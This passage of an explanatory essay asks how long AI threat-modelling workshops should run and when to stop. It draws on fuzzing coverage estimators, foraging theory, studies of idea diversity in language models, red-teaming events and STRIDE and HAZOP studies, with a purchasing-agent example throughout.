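| json | 2,612 | about 2,650 | 2,665 |
| wireshark | 427 | about 440 | 456 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | about 2,340 | 2,623 |
| OpenSSL | 1,041 | about 1,210 | 1,444 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | about 8,850 | 7,656 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | about 3,370 | 2,568 |

For four of the programs, the fuzzer had found more paths after 100 hours than the estimated total. The same happened with libxml2 when Böhme extended the run to 800 hours, by which time the fuzzer had found an average of 10,846 paths. The estimate is a lower bound, so this is expected, but a tester who treated it as the full total would have stopped too soon. For ffmpeg, the early estimate was far too high.

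Böhme reports that Chao1 came within 10% of the 100-hour estimate of the number of paths in 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for libxml2 and OpenSSL. He used the 100-hour estimate as the benchmark because the true number is unknown, so Chao1 may be less accurate than these results suggest. He also found that estimates went wrong when a fuzzer suddenly found an input that opened up a new part of a program. Something similar could happen in a workshop when an employee first asks what the agent might do over a whole year instead of with a single order.

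Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues' 2023 study covered 32 programs and 11 fuzzers, each running for a week. In all but one program, the fuzzers were still reaching more code at the end. For 22 programs, the amount of code reached rose in a straight line against the logarithm of time. If a list of threats grew like that, going from one hour to ten would add as many threats as going from six minutes to an hour. All seven statistical estimators in the study predicted maximums that the fuzzers later exceeded.

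The jackknife estimators were the most accurate in that study, and they are easy to calculate by hand. The simplest version adds $f_1$ to the number of routes seen, which gives 42 for the workshop, the same as Chao1. The next version adds $2f_1 - f_2$ instead and gives 48.

Researchers disagree on whether such estimates are usually too low or too high. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, say that the existing methods are unstable and often overestimate how much code is reachable. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the usual methods greatly underestimated the chance that bugs remain undiscovered, whereas Lee and Böhme found that they overestimated it. Estimation is difficult partly because a fuzzer learns from what it finds, which changes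 its chances of finding more. The same happens to employees when one route suggests another, which is a further reason to estimate from lists they wrote before talking.

Fuzzers also produce far more data than eight employees can, so an estimate from 60 mentions will be less accurate than one from fuzzing. The manufacturer can still use its estimates to compare two questions and see which has more left to find, but it shouldn't treat 42 as the number of routes it needs before stopping.

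A stop rule can also ignore findings that don't matter. In *Green Fuzzing*, Lipp, Elsner and colleagues (2023) proposed ending a test when the fuzzer stops reaching new code that a prediction model classifies as likely to be vulnerable. They report that this misses, on average, fewer than 0.5 of the 12.5 bugs a program contains. A facilitator could likewise count only routes that would cost the firm more than a year's earnings, so that new but minor ones don't keep the session going. The counts would be smaller, though, so the estimate would be even rougher.

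### When to move to another kind of threat

A team also has to decide when to leave one category of threat, such as fraud, for another, such as dependence on suppliers. Biologists have studied the same decision in animals that feed on scattered patches of food. As a bird eats the berries on a bush, the rest become harder to find, but flying to another bush takes time. In 1976 Eric Charnov worked out when the bird should leave, a result that biologists call the marginal value theorem. If $g(t)$ is the amount of food found after $t$ minutes on a bush and the flight takes $s$ minutes, the average rate is

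$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t + s}.$$

The rate is highest if the bird leaves when its current pace, $g'(t)$, has fallen to $R(t)$. Until then, another minute on the bush raises the average because it yields more than the average minute, and after that another minute lowers it.

Suppose a category contains ten routes and the group finds $10(1 - e^{-0.2t})$ of them in $t$ minutes. Switching to another category takes five minutes, because people have to read and absorb new material.

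| Minutes per category | Routes found | Routes per minute, including the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| 5.7 | 6.8 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 0.39 |

If we set the pace equal to the average rate and simplify, we get $e^{x} = x + 2$ with $x = 0.2t$, so $x \approx 1.15$ and $t \approx 5.7$ minutes. The group would leave with about a third of the category's ideas unfound. If switching took longer, the group would have reason to stay longer, since it would want more ideas from each category to make up for the lost time.

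People may follow something like this rule when they search their memory. Hills, Jones and Todd (2012), in *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory*, gave 141 students three minutes to type the names of animals. The students named 36.8 on average, in clusters such as pets or water animals. Their pauses grew longer towards the end of a cluster, and they tended to switch clusters when the pause reached about their personal average, as the theorem predicts. Students named about five fewer animals for each second of difference between their last pause in a cluster and their average pause.

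The result is a correlation, so students with better memories may simply have found the timing easier. The pattern also has a simpler explanation. *Random walks on semantic networks can resemble optimal foraging*, a reply to the study, shows that a computer moving at random through a network of associated words produces similar clusters and pauses, with no rule for when to switch categories. The theorem's arithmetic is correct in either case, but an organiser can't assume that people will instinctively leave a category at the best moment.

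A team that wants to find every serious route has a different aim from the bird's. Leaving after 5.7 minutes gives the highest rate only if there is always another fresh bush. Suppose the manufacturer has an hour and only four categories to cover. If the employees left each one after 5.7 minutes, they would finish in 43 minutes with about 27 of the 40 routes. If they spent ten minutes on each, they would use the whole hour and find about 35. With eight categories, they could not cover them all properly in an hour, so they would do better to leave each one early or book another meeting.

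The third they would leave behind would also probably include more of the unusual routes, since the obvious ones tend to come first.

When the group has no new category left to try, it should continue until the next route would cost more in staff time than it is worth. If one new route in 100 is serious, each is worth 200 euros on average, which is the cost of half an hour of the group's time. The group should therefore stop when new routes come more slowly than one every 30 minutes. In the example, that happens after about 20 minutes in a category, when the group has found 98% of the category's routes.

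## Do language models run out of new ideas?

A language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, can keep adding to a list of ideas at almost no cost for as long as somebody asks. Over many runs, though, a growing share of the items repeat earlier ones or vary a few familiar ideas. People's later ideas are usually somewhat more original than their early ones, but nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of models.

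### Order within one list

Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* that models show the serial order effect. They cite three works for this, but one of them, Beaty and Silvia's brick study, tested students, not models. In their own experiment, run in March 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o for original uses for a shoe and a fork in 81 separate chats. The model gave 43.8 uses per chat on average, compared with about 16 for each of 81 students. Two raters scored every use, but the analysis compares averages and best answers, so it can't show whether originality rose along the list.

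Researchers could answer this question with existing data. Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024), in *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, had eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, list uses for a brick and a paperclip. They counted how often consecutive answers belonged to different categories, and found no significant difference between the models and a group of students. They also used a program to score the uses for originality, but analysed only the average for each list. Their data are public, so somebody could compare the scores by position in the list.

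A rise with position would still need careful interpretation, because an item's place in a model's list may have nothing to do with how hard the item was for the model to produce. When Nath and colleagues asked for animals instead of uses, two of the eight models listed them only in alphabetical order.

Long lists can also drift off the question. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, had GPT-4 Turbo generate about 1,200 ideas in one session for products that college students might buy for under $50. They asked for 30 at a time and repeated the target market with each request, because ideas had become less and less relevant in earlier tests without this reminder. Late ideas in a list that drifts could score as more original because they no longer answer the question. For example, a list of ways a purchasing agent could ruin an appliance manufacturer might turn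 into a list of general business risks.

Comparing long lists with short ones doesn't show whether a model runs out of new ideas either. In December 2025 Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, without saying how many. Gemini 3 Pro gave 13.7 ideas per run and had the highest average originality (4.06 out of 5). GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave more than 150 per run and had lower averages. As with Marta and Jonas, this is a difference between lists, and the ideas within each long list may have got better, got worse or stayed about the same.

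### One long list or many separate runs

A team can ask a language model for a hundred ideas in one conversation, or for ten ideas in each of ten new conversations. In a single conversation, the model predicts each idea from text that includes the earlier ones. In separate conversations, it starts from the same prompt each time, with no record of its earlier ideas.

The earlier example of three uses with strengths of 60, 30 and 10 shows why this affects repetition. Suppose a model picks among them with those odds. If it sees its earlier answers and never repeats one, a list of three always contains the weakest use, most often in last place. If it instead gives one answer in each of three separate runs, the weakest use has a $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%, chance of appearing. With ten runs, the chance is 65%, and on average 60% of the answers are the strongest use.

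Showing a model its earlier answers doesn't necessarily lead it away from familiar ideas. *MetaMuse* (2025) describes a test in which models designed 1,200 algorithms for deciding what a computer should delete when its fast memory is full, with either all the earlier designs or none of them included in each prompt. The designs clustered around well-known methods, such as deleting whatever has gone unused the longest, and including the earlier designs did not reduce the clustering. The researchers grouped the algorithms by how well they performed on the same tasks, so an old method described in a new way did not count as new.

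The most detailed comparison of repetition within and between sessions comes from Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time, and did the same in 99 separate sessions with each of three models. Within a session, the model could see its earlier ideas. GPT-4o then sorted all the ideas, including its own, by the fitness goal they served, the psychological need they met and the form of the product. Portable dumbbells for travellers, for example, counted as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The three dimensions have 28 categories in total, which allow 810 combinations.

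Within a session, GPT-4o and people both added about one new category per idea, out of a possible three. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Deng and colleagues tested in August 2026, added 0.99 per idea, and Gemini 3.1 Pro added slightly fewer (0.90).

The models differed from people mainly in their first ideas. Ten people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions. The figure would be three if all ten first ideas were the same kind of product, so GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer model, began almost every session the same way.

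As a result, extra sessions soon produced mostly repeats. The table shows how many different combinations appeared in 100 ideas (ten sessions) and in all of the roughly 990 ideas. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Source of the ideas | Combinations in 100 ideas | Combinations in about 990 ideas | Further ideas per new combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59 | 208 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 89 | 18 |
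| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 | 63 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with a different persona in each session | 53 | 198 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with personas and a revision step | 68 | 263 | 5 |

These figures measure flexibility, not originality. Each product in a set can be unlike anything on the market while all of them resemble one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) also draws this distinction. The sessions were also only ten ideas long, so they don't show whether a model still produces new kinds of ideas at the fiftieth.

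How much a model seems to repeat itself depends heavily on what counts as a repeat. Haase and colleagues looked for identical wording and found that 99.5% of GPT-5.1's ideas were unique, while Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs. By this method, two differently worded suggestions to turn a bottle into a planter count as two ideas, but they count as one if ideas are grouped by category.

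### How many ideas are left

Meincke and colleagues used the share of repeats to estimate how many different product ideas GPT-4 could produce, much as ecologists estimate the number of species. They estimated about 3,700 ideas with a plain prompt and 4,700 when they told the model to list short ideas, make them bolder and more different, and then describe them.

Estimates like these are rough. In the simplest version of the method, every idea in a pool of $T$ is equally likely, and $N$ draws produce about

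$$U = T\,(1 - e^{-N/T})$$

different ones. With 1,200 draws, a pool of 3,700 gives about 1,025 different ideas and a pool of 4,700 gives about 1,059. A gap of a thousand in the ceiling therefore depends on 34 ideas in the sample. Meincke and colleagues used a program to decide which ideas were duplicates and acknowledge that a different cut-off would change the results. They also stress that such a number describes one way of prompting, and that nobody can infer from it how many ideas exist.

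### Starting each run somewhere else

Rerunning the same prompt does little for originality. Haase and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the plastic bottle data came from the model, the prompt and repetition of the same prompt.

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 41% | 51% |
| Which prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Same model and prompt, run again | 11% | 34% |

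Some prompts suit some models better than others. Prompts that cast the model as the most creative person on the planet, suggested different domains or warned against generic ideas raised originality, but an instruction to think step by step did not. The scores came from a program that tends to rate longer ideas higher, although correcting for length barely changed the ranking of the models.

Changing the starting point does more to widen the range of ideas. In some sessions, Deng and colleagues told the model to answer as a persona drawn at random from a large public collection, such as "a retired politician who has successfully campaigned for library funding". With GPT-4o, 99 such sessions matched the 208 combinations that 99 people produced. Sessions with personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs produced only 164, perhaps because the model associates those people with one another.

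However, each session became narrower. GPT-4o added 0.88 categories per idea with an ordinary persona and 1.02 without one. Deng and colleagues think the persona keeps influencing every later idea because it stays in the model's input. They reversed the narrowing with a revision step much like Meincke and colleagues', in which the model drafted ten short titles and revised them to differ more before writing out the ideas. People who followed a similar procedure did not produce a wider range of ideas than others.

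Part of the improvement may come from the model writing all ten ideas at once in the revision sessions. When Deng and colleagues repeated the procedure one idea at a time, adding revision to personas helped less. A threat-discovery team that tries revision should keep the first drafts, because asking for bolder ideas may remove forged invoices from the list.

Other prompts have had weaker effects. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that surprising or negative keywords partly counteracted the pull towards familiar solutions, and that telling models to "think outside the box" made a moderate difference. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) gave people and seven models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, a product, such as a backpack, and a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus. People's ideas became more original. The models' ideas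 started out more original than people's but did not improve overall. Only the highest-rated models improved, and only when the source was remote enough from the product.

The manufacturer could ask the model to answer as an insurance assessor in one session, a warehouse worker in another and an engineer at a switch supplier in a third. This would probably produce more kinds of route than three identical sessions. It wouldn't replace the real engineer, who knows which factory makes the switches this year, because a persona only changes which part of the model's training the answers draw on.

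### Checking the list

If a model can write a thousand routes in a few minutes, the main limit is the time people have to read them. Even finding the duplicates by hand takes a long time, because a list of $n$ items contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 items and about 719,000 for 1,200. For this reason, Meincke and colleagues used a program to compare the wording instead of human judges.

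Programs that merge duplicate ideas make mistakes that matter when the ideas are threats. Deng and colleagues found that a common similarity score rated a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope as similar (0.71) because both descriptions mentioned sensors and an app. Two people's near-identical suggestions about eating fruit scored only 0.37. At the manufacturer, a program might merge "the agent buys all switches from one supplier" with "the agent buys switches from five suppliers that share a factory". The second route is more dangerous because it looks safe in the order records. An employee should therefore check the merged items before anyone deletes them.

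Judging the ideas is even slower. For the backpack and cactus study, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,002 people to rate 2,800 ideas, with about ten people per idea. Each person rated only about 30 ideas, yet roughly a tenth of the raters failed at least half of the attention checks. Haase and colleagues used a program to score their 566,916 ideas. One person spending ten seconds on each would have needed almost 1,600 hours. None of these studies measured how long people take to judge whether a threat is plausible, which surely takes longer than rating a use for a bottle.

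The rule for staying longer in a meeting also works for reading a model's list. Let $p$ be the share of items that are new routes and $c$ the cost of reading one item. With $q$ and $V$ as before (the share of new routes that are serious and the value of finding one), reading on is worthwhile while

$$p\,q\,V > c.$$

Suppose an employee at the manufacturer needs two minutes per item, which costs the firm about 1.67 euros, and a serious route is again worth 20,000 euros. If one new route in 100 is serious, the employee should continue as long as at least one item in 120 is new. If only one in 1,000 is serious, at least one item in 12 has to be new to justify continuing.

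If routes repeated as quickly as fitness products did, about one in 24 items from plain reruns of GPT-5.6 Sol would be a new kind, which is enough in the first case but not the second. With personas and a revision step, one in five would be, which is enough in both. This assumes that the employee recognises every serious route. Someone who misses half of them, perhaps after reading forty versions of invoice fraud, would need twice as many new items to justify the time.

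## Do short threat workshops miss the unusual routes?

Nobody has tested whether short threat workshops miss the unusual routes. Published exercises on AI threats mostly last one and a half to six hours, and organisers usually fix the length in advance. None appears to have recorded when participants raised each route, so there is no direct evidence of what another hour would have added. The closest evidence comes from software security, where a team of experts overlooked serious threats even though it had time left.

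### How long AI threat exercises last

*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes workshops in which AI practitioners listed the risks of a companion chatbot. In *RiskLens* (2026), people with some AI experience assessed a product they chose. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) reports on Google's workshops about threats to people who use online services. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports on an exercise about AI agents.

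| Subject | Participants | Time | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 45, in eight groups of 4 to 7 | 1 hour 45 minutes | None |
| A product of one's choice | 21 | 1.5 to 2 hours | About ten minutes to choose the product |
| Online services | Five workshops, people from 15 countries | 6 hours | A talk on generative AI during the day |
| AI agents | Three groups with fixed members | One session on each of three days | An overview talk, then time to think alone |

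People spend only part of these workshops looking for threats. Google's six-hour workshop included introductions, a talk with questions, and at least two breaks. The three-day exercise on AI agents moved from scenarios to risks to possible remedies, so the search for risks probably took about a third of the time. Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, hosted experts on language model security for five days, but the programme had only one session for brainstorming problems.

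Most of these sessions seem to have ended because the scheduled time was up. In *RiskLens*, each person finished after working through a fixed series of steps. Some organisers spread the work over several meetings, as the Alan Turing Institute did for *Threat Modelling for Sleeper Agents in Agentic AI* (2025), whose three-hour online workshop was the third in a series. AI developers also promise such workshops. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to bring in experts to look for new threat scenarios if a model is found to make a known scenario possible from start to finish. The quoted commitment doesn't specify how long the experts should work or how they should decide when to stop.

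Other expert panels don't search for new routes, so their length is little evidence of how long a search should take. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts spent two hours online estimating how likely one particular misuse was to succeed. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated a fixed set of risks over three rounds. The 14 experts in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) received background reading and then brainstormed security projects rather than threats.

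### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

In the largest early exercise, held in August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tested language models from eight companies. Each person had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible. According to the organisers' announcement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part. If everyone took one turn, 165,000 messages is about 74 per person, or about one every 40 seconds.

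This format can show how often a model fails in ways the organisers already have in mind, but it gives nobody a reason to spend half an hour on a failure that isn't among the 21. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile operators' trade association, has the same limitation. Participants work in 25-minute sessions, and the organisers rank them by the number of tasks they complete.

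*Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the DEF CON organisers moved from one-off prompts towards a realistic evaluation in 2024. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports on the contest, in which 495 hackers looked for flaws in a single model and could earn money by showing that its published documentation needed to change. Hackers could therefore report problems that nobody had listed, but the contest still concerned one model's behaviour. A route such as the appliance manufacturer's five suppliers sharing one factory depends on things outside the model, so sending the model more messages would not reveal it.

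### Threats found per hour

In Zhou and colleagues' study, practitioners listed 244 risks in 14 hours of meetings, about 17 an hour per group. Software security teams find far fewer threats an hour, mainly because researchers count only threats that the team has worked out correctly.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured this with master's students in computer science. The students used STRIDE, a method in which people draw a diagram of how data moves through a system and check each part for six kinds of threat, such as impersonating a user or tampering with data. Ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had four supervised hours and then about ten days to finish at home. On average, each team's members spent a combined 25 hours on the task, about half of it writing up the results.

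On average, a team found 21 correct threats, missed 39 and reported five that were wrong. Teams found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour of searching, or 0.9 when the time spent on the write-up is included. At the students' search rate, the manufacturer's eight employees would find about 14 correct routes in an hour if they searched separately, and probably fewer if they had to take turns speaking.

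Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. Scandariato and colleagues say this may mean that extra time didn't guarantee a better analysis for these students. The evidence is weak, because with ten teams only a correlation above about 0.6 would have been statistically significant. Some teams may also have spent longer because they found the work difficult, so the comparison doesn't show what a team would have gained by continuing. But the teams differed much more in results than in hours. One found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its analysis, while another found 8 of 60. Who was in the team, or how its members worked, probably mattered more than a few extra hours.

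Shorter sessions gave similar rates. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), teams worked for about two hours and found 2.5 correct threats per team per hour with one version of STRIDE and 3.6 with the other. The rate per person was lower. The difference could easily be chance, since results with the second version varied widely from team to team.

### Two expert teams and one vehicle

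*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), the study closest to this question, recorded when two teams of car-industry experts found important threats. The teams analysed software that lets a driver or mechanic update a vehicle's electronics from a mobile phone. They received about 20 pages of material a week in advance, trained for three hours, and then had two three-hour sessions on separate days.

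One team of three used ordinary STRIDE, listing all the threats it could find and then ranking them. The other team, of four, first decided what most needed protecting and then looked for threats to it. The researchers later judged which threats were correct and how serious they were, and industry experts checked their judgements.

| Correct threats | Listed first, ranked later | Set priorities first | Found by both teams |
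|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 6 |

The team that listed first began looking for threats an hour into the first session. It found three high-priority threats that day and the fourth about 40 minutes into the next. It continued for roughly 80 minutes without finding another, then finished an hour early. The other team found the same four and four more, seven of its eight on the second day, so those 80 minutes without a new find did not mean that the important threats had run out.

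More time on the same checks might not have helped the first team. For some of the threats it missed, it had considered the right part of the system and written that there was no problem. Tuma and colleagues suggest that it either didn't discuss thoroughly enough whether an attack was feasible or overlooked the threats. The team also left 15 of its 27 entries too vague to judge. One read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The team that set priorities first spent more of its time working out how an attack could happen.

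If an employee at the manufacturer dismisses the five suppliers with "purchasing would notice", the facilitator would likewise need to ask how.

A comparison of two teams can't show which method is better. The teams also differed in size and membership, and Tuma and colleagues think team dynamics may explain some of the differences in how they worked. A high-priority threat isn't necessarily unusual, and the researchers did not rate originality.

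The overlap between the teams also gives a rough idea of what both missed. They found 19 different threats, 13 of which only one team had found. With two lists, Chao's formula puts the total at about

$$19 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\frac{13^2}{2\times 6} \approx 26.$$

For high-priority threats alone, the estimate is nine, one more than the teams found. Two lists are very few for such an estimate. The estimated total may also be too high, because the second team's method required skipping some of the less important places, which reduced the overlap between the lists.

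### Hazard studies in industry

Chemical engineers use a different stop rule. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team goes through a plant one section at a time. For each section it considers a series of guide words, such as "more flow", and asks what could cause that change and what would follow. The study ends when the team has applied every relevant guide word to every section, so its length depends on the size of the plant.

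*Table 4.17 Time Estimates for Using the HAZOP Study Method* (2004), from a US Department of Energy handbook, gives one to three days of team meetings for a small system and one to four weeks for a complex one, plus time for preparation and writing up. Even the meetings for a small system are therefore estimated to take longer than most of the AI workshops above. But a HAZOP team also discusses safeguards and assigns people to fix problems, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

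The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) advise keeping each session to half a day when a study will take several days, because the work becomes tedious. They also recommend a team of five to eight people who attend throughout. *Human factors in the HAZOP process*, from Western Australia's Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, warns that tiredness and time pressure make it harder to think of new scenarios. It recommends taking frequent breaks, spreading meetings over days, and starting each meeting with time for ideas people have had since the last one.

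Both regulators draw on experience and cite no measurements of ideas per hour. The same is true of *Rules of Thumb for HAZOP Study Time Estimation*, from the consultancy The Petro Solutions, which says teams rarely reach a steady pace on the first day because they are still learning the method and getting to know one another. If so, these studies start slowly, whereas people listing uses for a brick produce ideas fastest at the start.

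Guide words could also help a team find an unusual route without waiting for it to come to mind. At the manufacturer, the facilitator could apply the standard guide word "part of" to the step in which the agent compares offers, and ask whether the agent sees only part of what matters. It sees prices but not who makes the switches, and from there the employees might think of the single factory within a few minutes.

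However, a team can complete a checklist and still miss routes that aren't on it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers can specify most of the ways a nuclear plant or an aircraft can fail, but can't do the same for advanced AI systems, which do many kinds of work in open-ended surroundings. They describe one attempt to adapt the engineers' approach, in which assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on, and the areas of life it could affect, and consider how these combine. This is more systematic than starting from familiar scenarios, but nobody knows how much it leaves out.

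### From the brick to the AI system

The case against short workshops rests mostly on laboratory results about timing. Threat workshops differ from laboratory tasks in several ways, and not all of these differences are reasons to run longer sessions.

Participants in a threat workshop have to understand the system before they can find threats in it, whereas participants in a brick task already know what a brick is. In Tuma and colleagues' study, the first team needed an hour to draw its diagram, and the second used its whole first session. A system also has many parts, and each can prompt new ideas, as a new object does in the laboratory. Some routes involve several parts, so people may not see them until they have discussed each part. This suggests that a threat workshop needs much more time than a brick task, and that a short one would miss these multi-part routes in particular.

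A threat also needs a plausible chain of steps, which supports the same conclusion. A student can write "doorstop" in two seconds, but Scandariato and colleagues' students needed half an hour for each correct threat. Some late routes will lack a plausible chain, and Breslin's groups were rated lower on feasibility in their second round, so the rise in originality may be worth less in a threat workshop than in the laboratory.

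Specialists could reach unusual routes later or earlier than students. They know more past incidents, so they may take longer to work through what they remember before they start inventing routes. But a route that is unusual to a student may be one of the first a specialist thinks of. The software studies give no sign that experts are faster. Tuma and colleagues' teams found about 1.0 and 0.65 correct threats per person per hour, fewer than the students did, though the systems and counting rules were different.

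Following a diagram can remove the link between time and originality, because the team finds threats in the order in which it examines the parts. Both teams in the vehicle study found their first important threats early because they started with the drivers and mechanics who use the software, where some of those threats were. The serial order effect is more likely to appear when people list whatever comes to mind, as the practitioners in Zhou and colleagues' study did.

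The largest unknown is how fast a group runs out of routes. The table assumes that routes arrive along Bousfield and Sedgewick's curve and shows, for different speeds, the share of its eventual routes that a group would have found. A 105-minute workshop might leave 75 minutes for the search.

| Time to find 63% of the routes | After 30 minutes | After 75 minutes | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
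| 13 minutes, as for the dancers | 90% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 39% | 71% | 98% |
| 3 hours | 15% | 34% | 74% |

If workshop members find threats at the dancers' pace, a short workshop misses almost nothing they could have found. At the slowest pace in the table, it misses two thirds of the routes, probably including a disproportionate share of the unusual ones. Both are possible on current evidence, but the slower paces seem more likely for a complex system, given how long people take to work out one correct threat.

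### What would settle the question

Zhou and colleagues argue that people who start from nothing focus on obvious risks, such as privacy, and overlook risks that spread through society. They tested a remedy with 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries. Some teams started from the practitioners' list of risks, and others from a list that language models produced while role-playing different people affected by the chatbot. The teams with the language models' list found more risks overall, and more systemic ones.

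This suggests the practitioners' short workshops were a poor starting point for finding systemic risks. But the study compared starting lists, not session lengths, so it can't show whether the practitioners would have found them with another hour.

In *RiskLens*, participants drew their own picture of a product's risks, looked at past incidents involving AI, and could then revise the drawing. Comparing the two versions would show what a person had left out at first, but again the incidents, rather than the extra time, might have prompted the additions.

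To test the claim about short workshops, organisers would have to let sessions run longer than usual and record the minute when someone first raised each route. They would also note whether that person had thought of the route before the meeting, and list the routes the group dismissed, with reasons. Afterwards, judges who didn't know the timing would rate how plausible, serious and unusual each route was. Short workshops would be missing something if a substantial number of serious, unusual routes first appeared after such workshops normally end.

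Later discoveries would add to this record. If testers, another team or a real incident revealed a new route within the next year, the organisers could check both lists for it. If the group had dismissed the route, its workshops need better discussion, and if nobody in the room could have known about it, they need different participants. A longer session could have helped the group find only the remaining routes.

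One workshop would not be enough to show whether later routes are more often serious and unusual. Suppose people raise 18 routes in the first hour and six in the second, and that 10% of the first group and 20% of the second are both serious and unusual. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 150 routes from the second hour, or about 25 workshops, and more if routes from the same workshop tend to resemble one another. Zhou and colleagues ran eight workshops, so several organisations would probably have to pool their records.
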